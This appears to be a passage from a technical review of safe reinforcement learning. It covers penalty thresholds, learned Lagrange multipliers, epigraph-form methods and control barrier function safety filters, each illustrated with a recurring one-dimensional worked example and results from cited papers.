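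The reward function matters as much as the horizon. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching the right orbit and staying there, any positive penalty made it safe. They then rewarded it for being near the right height, whatever its speed. This also rewarded some states in which the satellite passed through that height too fast to recover. The required penalty rose to 111, although the reward was never more than 1. When they instead penalised high speeds and thruster use, the required penalty rose to 136, because some safe states now had low values.

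The penalty can be smaller if it repeats. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) penalizes the agent by C at every step after failure, forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, failure follows within H steps and the discount factor is γ, then by the same reasoning C must exceed 1/γ^H − 1. That is about 1.9 for γ = 0.9 and H = 10. The threshold still grows exponentially with H, reaching about 193 for H = 50 at the same γ.

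### Failures that take arbitrarily long

The theorem assumes that T is finite. Massiani and colleagues point out that in continuous time, a finite T requires non-Lipschitz dynamics. Most models in control theory have Lipschitz dynamics, meaning that a small change in the state changes the velocity by at most a proportional amount. In these models, a state just outside the kernel can behave almost like one just inside it for a very long time.

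For example, suppose an agent has the dynamics dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and fails at x = 2. Like a leaning pole, it drifts outward faster the further it is from x = 0. At x = 1 its strongest inward action just cancels the drift, and beyond that point it cannot avoid failing. But from x = 1 + ε it can delay failure for ln(1/ε) seconds, which is 4.6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 seconds for ε = 0.000001. This delay grows without bound as ε shrinks, so the formula gives no finite p*.

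Sometimes no finite penalty is large enough to guarantee safety. Suppose this agent earns x per second, has a discount horizon of 0.5 seconds and receives a one-off penalty of 100 for failing. If it stays at x = 1, its discounted total is 0.5. If it moves to x = 1.005 and then resists the drift, its discounted earnings rise by about 0.005 before it fails 5.3 seconds later. By then discounting has reduced the penalty to 0.0025, so the agent does better by crossing x = 1. When it crosses by a small distance ε, the gain is proportional to ε, but the delay before failure makes the discounted penalty proportional to ε². A larger penalty therefore makes the agent cross by less but doesn't stop it from crossing.

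With a horizon of 2 seconds, the discounted penalty is proportional to √ε instead, and the agent never gains by crossing. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Massiani and colleagues leave open which conditions would cover systems like this.

They also argue that the assumption is often more realistic than the model that contradicts it. A standard model of walking predicts that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps, which does not happen to real walkers. Similarly, honeybees slow down so steadily as they land that in theory they never touch the surface, but in reality their legs reach it.

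### When some risk is allowed

These thresholds all apply to an agent that must never fail. If the designer allows a small risk, a penalty in the reward may not single out the right policy. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state example. At each step, an agent in a safe state can stay there for no reward or take an action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is γ = 0.1, and the discounted risk must not exceed η = 0.01. They calculate that the agent may then take the risky action with a probability θ of at most 0.1, and that the best policy uses exactly θ = 0.1.

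With a penalty p, the agent's objective becomes 0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1p). If p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, so the agent always fails. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, and the agent uses none of the permitted risk. At p* = 10, the objective is zero for every θ, so a policy that always fails scores the same as one that meets the budget exactly.

Duality theory, which relates constrained problems to penalised ones, guarantees that some optimal policy at p* = 10 meets the budget, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. That policy has to choose between the two actions at random. An agent that only maximises reward has a reason to randomise only when both actions are equally good, in which case every mixture of them earns the same reward. The problem disappears when the budget is zero, because the agent can then maximise reward inside the kernel.

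A kinked penalty on the excess over the budget would break the tie. Subtracting ρ·max(0, 0.1θ − 0.01), with ρ above 1, makes θ = 0.1 the only optimum. *CSPO* (2026) describes such penalties for reinforcement learning and notes that only certain non-smooth ones are exact at a finite weight. But the excess depends on an average over many runs, so the designer cannot express it as a reward for a single step.

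When the environment is random, some risk may be unavoidable, and a penalty can at most make the agent minimise its probability of failure. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty large enough to do this in undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or a failure. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest reward per step, multiplied by D/C. The diameter, D, is the longest expected time any policy takes to end the run. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely.

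A riskier policy can gain at most the reward gap times D but raises the probability of failure by at least C, so the penalty must exceed the reward gap times D, divided by C. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and D is 10 steps, the penalty has to exceed 10 when C = 1 and 100 when C = 0.1. An agent with less control needs a larger penalty because it gives up more reward for each failure it can avoid.

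### Agents that act at random

Many learning algorithms deliberately keep the agent's actions random. In entropy-regularised learning, the agent maximises its reward plus a temperature α times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty can rule out an unsafe action.

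*Viability of Future Actions* proves an approximate guarantee for systems with finitely many states and actions: for any temperature α and any tolerance δ, there is a finite penalty above which every unsafe action has a probability of at most δ in every viable state. If the agent has one safe and one unsafe action, reducing the probability of the unsafe one to 0.001 requires a penalty that makes its value 6.9α lower than the safe one's. Reducing it to one in a million requires a gap of 13.8α, only twice as large. But the required gap grows in proportion to the temperature, so any fixed penalty becomes too small if the temperature rises far enough.

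The tolerance applies to each choice, so the risk accumulates over a run. An agent that takes an unsafe action with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of taking at least one.

After training, the designer can remove the randomness and always use the most probable action. The paper proves that the resulting policy is fully safe when the penalty exceeds some finite value. Training still uses the random policy, so the agent can still fail while it is learning.

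Rewarding randomness also keeps the agent away from limits, because it has fewer safe actions to choose from near them. The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum that earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40°, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. Leaning beyond 90° counted as failure and incurred a penalty of 90. Agents trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances to their actions during testing. A simulated hopping robot, trained with a penalty of 500, also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

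### The cost of a very large penalty

Designers rarely know R, T or inf V, so they usually cannot calculate the threshold. Any penalty above it is enough in theory, but an enormous one tends to make learning harder. *CSPO* warns that large weights amplify the random variation in the gradients that guide learning and can make the agent too cautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training in a small grid world, while penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies. They suggest estimating the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far.

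A more basic problem is that the proof of the threshold p* does not cover neural networks. It assumes that a penalty can lower the values of doomed states without affecting those of safe states. A network computes both with the same parameters, so a large penalty on doomed states may also distort its estimates for the safe states next to them. Massiani and colleagues say it remains open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case.

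## Can the penalty weight be learned instead of fixed?

A designer who cannot calculate a sufficient penalty weight can learn one during training. The usual rule raises the weight while the agent violates the constraint and lowers it while the agent satisfies the constraint with a margin. The learned weight is called a Lagrange multiplier because, if it converges, it normally converges to the multiplier from the previous section.

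### The case against fixed weights

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that a fixed weight is the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. It criticizes the weighted sum, which adds the constrained quantity itself to the cost. In the recurring example, this means subtracting λ(x − 1) from the reward everywhere, so the agent earns a bonus for staying well inside the limit. The agent comes to rest at x = 2 − λ. Only λ = 1 puts it exactly at the limit, while λ = 0.9 leaves a violation of 0.1 and λ = 1.1 leaves 0.1 of safe space unused.

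Sometimes no weight works. Their example minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best permitted point is x = arcsin ε, which is about 0.52 for ε = 0.5. The weighted sum cos x + c·sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly cautious. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier, 0.58 for this limit, gives x = π/2.

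Ramirez and colleagues concede that their critique does not apply to classical penalties, which are nonzero only when a constraint is violated. In their own example, if the designer instead adds c·max(0, sin x − 0.5), the minimum is at the right point for every c above 1.73. The example is therefore evidence against weighted sums, but not against the exact penalties of the previous section.

Their second complaint is that tuning the penalty weight takes too much computation. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. A bisection search needed seven full training runs to find a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of the target. The poor penalty weights wasted computation but did almost no harm to training accuracy, which was above 99.9% in all seven runs.

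In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, although only half of the data belonged to that class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values, first as fixed weights and then as learning rates for a multiplier. None of the fixed weights hit the 70% target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The multiplier hit the target for 15 of the 20 learning rates, with an accuracy of 84%. It settled at 1.83, between those two fixed weights, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. The experiment shows that the multiplier is easier to tune, but not that it reaches solutions a fixed weight cannot.

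They also argue that constraints help with accountability, because raising the limit ε visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight may look like routine tuning. But they accept that penalties suit mere preferences, that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data, and that multipliers can oscillate or diverge. The simplest multiplier rule fails on their own cosine example.

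### The multiplier as a second dynamical system

To see where the oscillation comes from, let t be training time and let x be the position where the current policy brings the agent to rest. Training moves x in the direction that increases reward minus penalty, while the multiplier responds to the violation:

dx/dt = (2 − x) − λ

dλ/dt = k(x − 1)

Here k is the multiplier's learning rate, and λ cannot fall below zero. The values of x and λ both stop changing only at x = 1 and λ = 1, so if they settle, x settles at its limit and λ at the correct weight.

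Writing y = x − 1 and combining the two equations gives:

y″ + y′ + ky = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction, where k is the stiffness and the friction comes from the curvature of the reward. The system oscillates when k exceeds 1/4, because the multiplier keeps rising until the violation is gone, and by then the multiplier is too large.

The designer can add friction by making the penalty depend on the current violation as well as its history. If the total weight is λ + c(x − 1), the middle term becomes (1 + c)y′, and the oscillation disappears when (1 + c)² ≥ 4k. The table shows results for training that starts from the nominal policy, with x = 2 and λ = 0. Total violation is the excess over x = 1, added up over training time.

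| Learning rate k | Damping c | Lowest x during training | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | never below 1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

With k = 1/4, the policy doesn't oscillate, but it approaches the limit from the unsafe side and violates it throughout training. With k = 4 and no damping, the policy first reaches the limit at t = 0.94, falls to 0.56, and then rises to 1.20.

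No choice of k and c eliminates the violation. The multiplier is k times the running total of x − 1, so it can rise from 0 to 1 only after the policy has accumulated a net violation of 1/k. This is why multiplier methods break constraints during training even when they work as intended. Preventing these violations requires a good initial guess for λ or a mechanism that changes the agent's actions directly, such as a safety filter.

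The damping term c(x − 1) is the slope of the quadratic penalty ½c(x − 1)². With c = 3, that penalty alone would leave the agent at x = 1.25, past the limit of 1. Adding a multiplier removes the violation because it supplies a push at the limit, where the penalty's slope is zero. This combination is called the augmented Lagrangian method.

In the cosine example, the objective curves the wrong way, so the friction is negative and the undamped pair moves away from the solution. By the same calculation, c must exceed about 1.54 for the solution to be stable when ε = 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues used a damping of 12 and recovered the correct answer at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

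### Borrowing better controllers

In control engineering terms, the basic multiplier rule is an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error. The standard improvement is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its trend. In the recurring example, k is the integral gain and c is the proportional gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains which work on one task often fail on another.

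Their alternative is active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that disturbs the cost, including noise and the changing policy, as a single unknown quantity, estimates that quantity from recent costs and cancels it. It also replaces the fixed budget d with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and sinks smoothly to d. If e is the cost minus this target, the multiplier is:

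λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)·e + (k₂ + ω)·de/dt + ωk₁·∫e dt − d²r/dt²

The gain ω sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts, and the method calculates a lower bound for ω during training. If r is fixed at d, the last term vanishes and the formula is exactly a PID controller. The disturbance estimate therefore changes only the gains, and the moving target adds the only new term.

The moving target seems to matter a great deal. In a task where a simulated racing car drives to a goal, the full method exceeded its budget in 33% of training, compared with 65% without the moving target and 79% for ordinary PID. This is a little surprising, because a gentle target allows early violations. In the recurring example with k = 4 and no damping, lowering the target from 2 to 1 as 1 + (1 + t)e^(−t) almost eliminates the swing to 0.56, but the policy is still at x = 1.49 at t = 2, long after the plain rule first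 reached the limit. A moving target therefore helps most when repeated oscillation causes most of the violations, rather than the initial approach.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main comparison with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of training spent in violation for two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with three multiplier rules.

| Task and algorithm | Integral only | PID | ADRC |
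|---|---|---|---|
| Car pushing a box, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Car pushing a box, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| Racing car, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racing car, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |

The results varied considerably between seeds. With two other algorithms, DDPG and TD3, the choice of rule made almost no difference on the racing task (68% to 75% throughout). Even in the best case in the table, the agent violated the constraint for more than a quarter of training.

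In a swimming task with PPO, the finished policies had a violation rate of 14% and a return of 29.4 under ADRC, compared with 28% and 30.1 under PID. With TRPO, ADRC had both a lower violation rate than PID (12% compared with 38%) and a higher return (36.3 compared with 28.7). But ADRC still needs tuning. On the racing task, raising k₁ from 0.01 to 1 increased its violation rate from 20% to 70%, only slightly below PID's rate.

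### What a settled multiplier guarantees

A multiplier stops changing when the average cost equals the budget, or when the average cost is below the budget and the multiplier is zero. It therefore enforces only the CMDP's limit on average cost, and individual runs can still go far over budget.

Suppose the recurring agent's target is at x = 2 in half of its runs and at x = 0.5 in the other half, and a single multiplier λ keeps the average of x − 1 at zero. The agent rests at 2 − λ in the first group and at 0.5 − λ in the second, so λ settles at 0.25. The agent then rests at 1.75 in the first group, far over the limit of 1, and at 0.25 in the second, where it would have been safe at 0.5 without the penalty. Costs in practice are usually not negative, but the same thing happens whenever the budget is positive, because runs under the budget offset runs over it.

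*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) shows by experiment how far the average and the frequency of violations can diverge. The agent adapts to unfamiliar tasks from its history of interaction, without changing its network. The method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier λ that starts at zero and changes after each episode according to whether the cost was over or under budget. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

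For a fixed history, the expected predicted cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of ĉ across actions. The multiplier therefore has little effect when all actions have nearly the same predicted cost. It also cannot account for an action that has a low cost now but leads to problems later, and the paper states that the method does not guarantee the agent will meet its budget.

The table compares A-Lag with Safe AD, which uses the same kind of network without the multiplier, on two simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a hidden speed limit. The figures are averages over three seeds, and episodes within budget count as zero excess cost.

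| Robot | Method | Episodes over budget | Mean excess cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | 2.2 | 350.9 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | 2.2 | 286.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | 2.5 | 206.7 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | 2.0 | 218.5 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD on both robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, but it went over budget more often on HalfCheetah. On Ant it went over budget half as often, but by about twice as much each time. The multiplier accounted for only a small part of the improvement on Ant, since A-Lag with λ held at zero already went over budget in just 21.0% of episodes. In three other environments, where the agent had to find a hidden goal, A-Lag went over budget less often, though only barely in one of them, and its return was 5 to 7% lower.

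Counting only violations and setting the budget to zero stops safe runs from offsetting unsafe ones, but it also tends to make training unstable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*. The measured violation is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and the policy updates grow in proportion to the multiplier.

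### A multiplier for every state

Another remedy is to give each situation its own multiplier. In the example with two targets, the multiplier would settle at 1 for the dangerous runs and 0 for the others. The agent would then rest at the correct positions, x = 1 in the dangerous runs and x = 0.5 in the others.

A continuous state space needs infinitely many multipliers, so researchers train a neural network to output one for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that using a network makes oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier at a dangerous state, it also tends to raise the multipliers at safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network may stop outputting the large multiplier that state needs.

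Their method, SAC-ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty, which damps the oscillation as in the recurring example. It also calculates what each multiplier should be after an update and trains the network to match that number, instead of adjusting the network's parameters directly in response to violations. The target is:

λ_new(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

Here ρ is the weight of the quadratic penalty, and F(x) is the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow from state x under the current policy. An agent starting from x remains safe forever under this policy exactly when F(x) = 0.

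Because F is never negative, these multipliers could again only rise. The experiments used the constraint F(x) ≤ 0.1, which lets the multipliers fall but weakens the safety guarantee. With the paper's discount of 0.99 per step, an agent could meet this constraint at its starting state and still have an unsafe step 230 steps later. Training also applied the constraint at the states the agent visited, where F would rise above 0.1 as the unsafe step got closer.

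The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the resulting policy is optimal and safe. But the proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that the reward is concave in the policy, and that F is convex in it. Neural-network policies generally don't satisfy the last two conditions, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight simulated navigation and running tasks, with five seeds each, against baselines that included a single multiplier, a PID multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network. SAC-ALaM had the highest normalised return and the lowest normalised cost, averaged over the tasks. The single multiplier and the ordinary network oscillated heavily. In the hardest tasks, where the agent had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, the single multiplier led to severe violations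 and the PID version was too cautious to perform well.

The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since they grew in the area around each obstacle as the agent's speed increased, and a faster agent needs more room to brake.

### Replacing the multiplier with a cost budget

The epigraph form dispenses with multipliers altogether. Instead of asking how much weight a violation should get, it asks for the smallest cost budget z that a safe path can meet. (The epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph.) Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, use it for several agents acting together in continuous time. They define:

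V(x, z) = minimum over policies of max{ worst violation on the path, total cost − z }

The violation at each moment is −h. If V(x, z) is zero or less, some path from x stays safe and costs no more than z. The smallest z for which V(x, z) is zero or less is the lowest cost achievable from x under the hard constraint.

If the agent in the recurring example chooses only its resting point x, with cost ½(x − 2)² and violation x − 1, the smallest workable budget is z = 0.5, which gives x = 1. If the designer sets z = 0.3, no resting point satisfies both the budget and the limit, and the best compromise is x = 1.10, slightly over the limit. With z = 0.7, the agent stops at x = 0.90. The designer therefore has to choose the budget correctly, just as with a weight, but the definition of V provides a direct test of whether the budget is too small.

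The epigraph form also solves the cosine problem, which no weighted sum could solve. For ε = 0.5, the smallest workable budget is cos(0.52) ≈ 0.87. At that budget, any larger x breaks the limit and any smaller x exceeds the budget, so the larger of the two excesses is lowest exactly at the solution, x ≈ 0.52.

The maximum has another advantage in continuous time. Under a hard constraint, the best achievable cost is finite inside the viability kernel and infinite outside it, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. V has no jump, because it measures how bad the violation is instead of ruling it out. If the agent does not discount future costs, the budget shrinks at the rate ℓ at which it incurs them, and V satisfies a modified Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

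max{ −h(x) − V, minimum over u of [ ∂V/∂x·dx/dt − ℓ·∂V/∂z ] } = 0

So at each state, either the present violation is the worst on the path or V stays constant under the best action.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Lagrangian, trust-region and control-barrier baselines on multi-agent navigation and running tasks. They evaluated each policy over 100 episodes and counted an episode as a violation if any unsafe event occurred. Their method had nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every task. In two of the tasks, they also deliberately trained with the wrong budget. Budgets that were too small greatly increased violations and reduced cost only a little, while budgets that were too large made the agents safer but increased cost, as in the recurring example.

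Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to vehicles that must follow a planned route without collisions. Their policy's inputs include the remaining budget, which shrinks as tracking errors accumulate. The budget changes the direction of the policy's updates without making them larger, which avoids the instability that Yang and colleagues attribute to growing multipliers. They report more stable training than with Lagrangian methods, including in tests that combined a real vehicle with simulated traffic.

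While driving, their controller searches for a suitable budget at every step, using a learned network to predict whether the resulting path would be safe. Because an error in that network could make the budget too small and the vehicle too aggressive, the controller requires the predicted safety value to clear the limit by a small margin. If no budget in the permitted range passes this test, the controller uses the largest one, which puts the most emphasis on safety but does not ensure that the path is safe.

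## How does a control barrier function keep the agent inside the safe set?

Penalties and multipliers change the agent's objective but leave every action available. A control barrier function (CBF) rules out actions instead, by limiting how fast the safety function h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the barrier rate α, a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h is large and the agent can approach the limit quickly. The permitted speed of approach shrinks with h, and at h = 0 the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition that h must not fall.

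### Why h never turns negative

To prove that this keeps the agent safe, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [h·e^(αt)] = (dh/dt + αh)·e^(αt)

Under the inequality, the bracket is never negative, so h·e^(αt) never falls below its starting value, h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives:

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If h(0) is positive, the right-hand side stays positive forever, so the agent can get arbitrarily close to the limit but never crosses it.

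Unlike Nagumo's theorem, this proof does not need h to have a nonzero slope at the boundary. In the counterexample from Konda and colleagues, where h = x³ and dx/dt = −1, the barrier inequality requires 3x² ≤ αx³. This fails once x drops below 3/α, before the agent reaches the boundary, whereas Nagumo's test is satisfied even though the agent leaves the safe set.

An older condition required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. That also keeps the agent safe, but it never lets the agent reduce its safety margin, so a car 100 metres from a wall could never drive to 99 metres. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) relaxed the condition to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Here α can be any class-K function, meaning one that is continuous and strictly increasing with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a positive constant times h.

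The general version lets the designer choose how fast h may fall as the agent nears the boundary. With α(h) = 5h², for example, h can fall at a rate of 5 when h = 1 but only 0.05 when h = 0.1, where the linear version with α = 5 would allow 0.5. The general condition is also no stricter than necessary. If some policy keeps the agent inside a closed and bounded safe set, and the slope of h is not zero on the boundary, then h satisfies the inequality for some class-K function.

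The condition also pushes the agent back toward the safe set if it starts outside. When h is negative, −αh is positive, so h has to rise. The proof above still applies, so the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). If the agent in our running example starts at x = 1.2 with α = 5, it must at first move back at a speed of at least 1, and it is within 0.01 of the limit after 0.6 seconds. Ames and colleagues point out that this matters in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system over a limit that it would never cross in theory.

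The first CBFs of this kind lacked this property because they grew to infinity at the boundary of the safe set, like a logarithmic barrier, and had no meaning outside it. Functions that fall to zero at the boundary also seemed to give smoother commands in simulations by Ames, Xu and colleagues.

### Choosing the nearest permitted action

The proof assumes that the agent always has an action that satisfies the inequality. This is what makes a safety function a CBF. Formally, h is a CBF if there is a class-K function α(h) such that, at every state:

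maximum over permitted u of dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If a policy always picks an action that satisfies the inequality, and its actions do not change too abruptly from one state to the next, it makes the safe set forward invariant.

Usually many actions satisfy it. A safety filter picks the one closest to the nominal action, u_nom. With the dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate dh/dt has the form a + b·u, where a is the part the agent cannot influence and b is the effect of its action on h. The filter solves:

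minimise ½|u − u_nom|² subject to a + b·u ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic program (QP), meaning the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Computers can solve such programs fast enough for use at every control step. With a single constraint and no other limits on u, a formula gives the solution directly.

Let s = a + b·u_nom + αh be the margin by which the nominal action satisfies the constraint. If s is zero or more, the filter leaves the action alone. If s is negative, the nearest permitted action lies on the constraint's edge, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to the edge, in the direction of b. So u = u_nom + μb for some positive μ. Substituting this into the constraint, which now holds with equality, gives s + μ|b|² = 0, and therefore:

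u = u_nom + max(0, −s/|b|²)·b

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for a nominal action of zero. It also proves that the resulting action changes smoothly enough for the safety theorem to apply if b is never zero.

The factor μ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the filter calculates it from the current state instead of learning it from past violations, so the filter can protect an agent starting in its first episode. However, the filter needs a model of the dynamics to calculate a and b.

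### The filter in the recurring example

In the recurring example, h = 1 − x and dh/dt = −u, so a = 0 and b = −1. The formula reduces to:

u = min(2 − x, α(1 − x))

If α = 5 and the agent starts at x = 0, it first follows its nominal policy. The two terms are equal at x = 0.75, which the agent reaches after 0.47 seconds, when its speed is 1.25. From then on the filter sets the speed, and the distance to the limit decays as 0.25·e^(−5t), with t counted from that moment.

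The multiplier is zero until the filter acts and tends to 1 as the agent nears x = 1. The kinked penalty also became exact at a weight of 1, because both have to cancel the same pull from the target. However, the filter starts acting before the agent reaches the limit, while the kinked penalty stops a reactive agent abruptly at x = 1.

A small α makes the agent cautious and slow, while a large α lets it keep its nominal speed for longer and then brake harder:

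| Barrier rate α | Filter first acts at | Time to reach x = 0.99 | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 | 4.61 s | 1 |
| 2 | x = 0 | 2.30 s | 4 |
| 5 | x = 0.75 | 1.11 s | 6.25 |
| 20 | x = 0.95 | 0.72 s | 21 |

Without a filter, the agent would reach x = 0.99 after 0.68 seconds, so at α = 20 the filter delays it very little. The guarantee is the same in every row because this agent can change its velocity instantly. For a machine with limited braking, the values in the last column may determine which α is possible.

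### A hard limit with a soft goal

Instead of correcting a finished policy, the designer can put the goal into the quadratic program too. The usual tool is a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If some action always achieves dV/dt ≤ −cV for a positive constant c, the agent can approach the goal exponentially, by the same reasoning as for h. The combined program is:

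minimise |u|² + λδ² subject to

dV/dt ≤ −cV + δ

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The slack variable δ lets the agent fall short of the goal condition, with a penalty for doing so. The safety condition has no slack, so the goal is a soft constraint and safety is a hard one.

Xu and colleagues show that this program always has a solution if the agent's actions are unlimited and always affect h, because some action then satisfies the safety condition and δ can be as large as necessary. They also show that if an action û meets both conditions without slack, the minimum value of the objective is at most |û|², so δ² is at most |û|²/λ. The designer can therefore make the slack as small as desired by choosing a large enough λ.

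When the safety and goal conditions conflict, the program relaxes the goal condition. In the recurring example, let V = (x − 2)². At x = 1 the safety condition forbids moving outward, so V cannot decrease. The program chooses u = 0 and δ = c, and the agent stays at the limit however large λ is.

Adaptive cruise control is the standard application. The driver sets a speed, but the car must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Ames, Xu and colleagues use V = (v − 22)² for a desired speed of 22 m/s, where v is the car's speed. Their safety function is h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance to the car in front in metres, so the car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it. In their simulation, the car started 150 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s. It reached the desired speed while it had room, then slowed to match the car in front, and h stayed positive throughout. However, it accelerated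 and braked harder than typical comfort limits allow, because the program did not limit the force at its wheels.

In *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Zinage and Bakolas (2025) combine V, h and the limits on the action into one function. If such a function exists, the quadratic program has a solution even with limited actions. They prove that such a function exists under mild conditions.

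### When the action affects h only later

The filter's formula divides by |b|², which is zero when the action does not appear in dh/dt, so the formula fails in that case. This case is common because most machines control forces, which change velocity first and position only afterwards. Suppose the agent in the running example sets its acceleration instead of its velocity, so that dx/dt = v and dv/dt = u. Then h = 1 − x gives dh/dt = −v, which does not contain u.

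High-order CBFs solve this by applying the barrier inequality twice. Define a second safety function:

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h = α₁(1 − x) − v

Keeping ψ at or above zero is the same as satisfying the original barrier inequality, and ψ contains the velocity, so its rate of change contains u. The filter therefore enforces dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which works out as:

u ≤ α₁α₂(1 − x) − (α₁ + α₂)v

The guarantee follows in two steps. By the earlier proof, ψ never turns negative if it starts at zero or above. This makes h satisfy its own barrier inequality, so the same is true of h. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) proves the result for any number of steps, with one barrier inequality for each time the designer has to differentiate h before the action appears.

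The agent now has to start with ψ ≥ 0 as well as h ≥ 0, so its starting speed can be at most α₁(1 − x). If it starts strictly inside the limit, a large enough α₁ always satisfies this condition. But if it starts exactly at the limit and is moving outward, no α₁ does.

Ames and colleagues describe a simulation in which a two-legged robot used this method to place each foot on a stepping stone. That requirement applies only at the end of the step, whereas a barrier has to hold throughout, so the designers drew two circles and required the moving foot to stay inside one and outside the other. Any path that met both constraints ended on the stone. The constraints concern the foot's position, but the robot controls its joint torques, so the filter had to use the second derivative of each constraint.

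The choice of class-K function matters more here than in the simple case. Suppose the agent can decelerate at a rate of at most 2. As with the car and the wall, it can stop in time only if v² ≤ 4(1 − x), which allows a speed of 2 at x = 0. With α₁ = 5, the speed limit at x = 0 is 5, so the method would accept states from which the agent cannot stop in time. With α₁ = 1, the agent can brake hard enough to stay within the speed limit from any start between x = −1 and x = 1. But this limit is needlessly strict near x = 1. At x = 0.99 the agent may move at only 0.01, although it could stop in time from a speed of 0.2.

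Replacing α₁h with √(4h) would match the brakes exactly, but the slope of √(4h) is infinite at h = 0, where the theorem needs a smooth function. Xiao and Belta compared square-root, linear and quadratic functions in simulated cruise control and found that the results depended heavily on which function was used.

As with ordinary CBFs, the designer can extend these functions to negative values so that the conditions are still defined after a violation. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) takes this approach.

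### Why limited actions make a valid function hard to find

If actions are unlimited and always affect h, any such safety function is a CBF, because a strong enough action can always satisfy the inequality. This may not hold when actions are limited. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) distinguishes a candidate CBF, which only describes the right set, from a valid CBF, which also satisfies the inequality at every state in that set. The safe set of a valid CBF must lie inside the viability kernel.

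The cruise controller's function h = D − 1.8v fails this test once braking is limited. If the car brakes at a rate β while closing at speed w on a car moving at constant speed, then dh/dt = 1.8β − w, which must be at least zero when h = 0. A car doing 22 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s would have to brake at 6.7 m/s², but the limit in the simulations was a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s². By the time the filter acted, no permitted action would be enough, and the quadratic program would have no solution. This failure is discussed in the next section.

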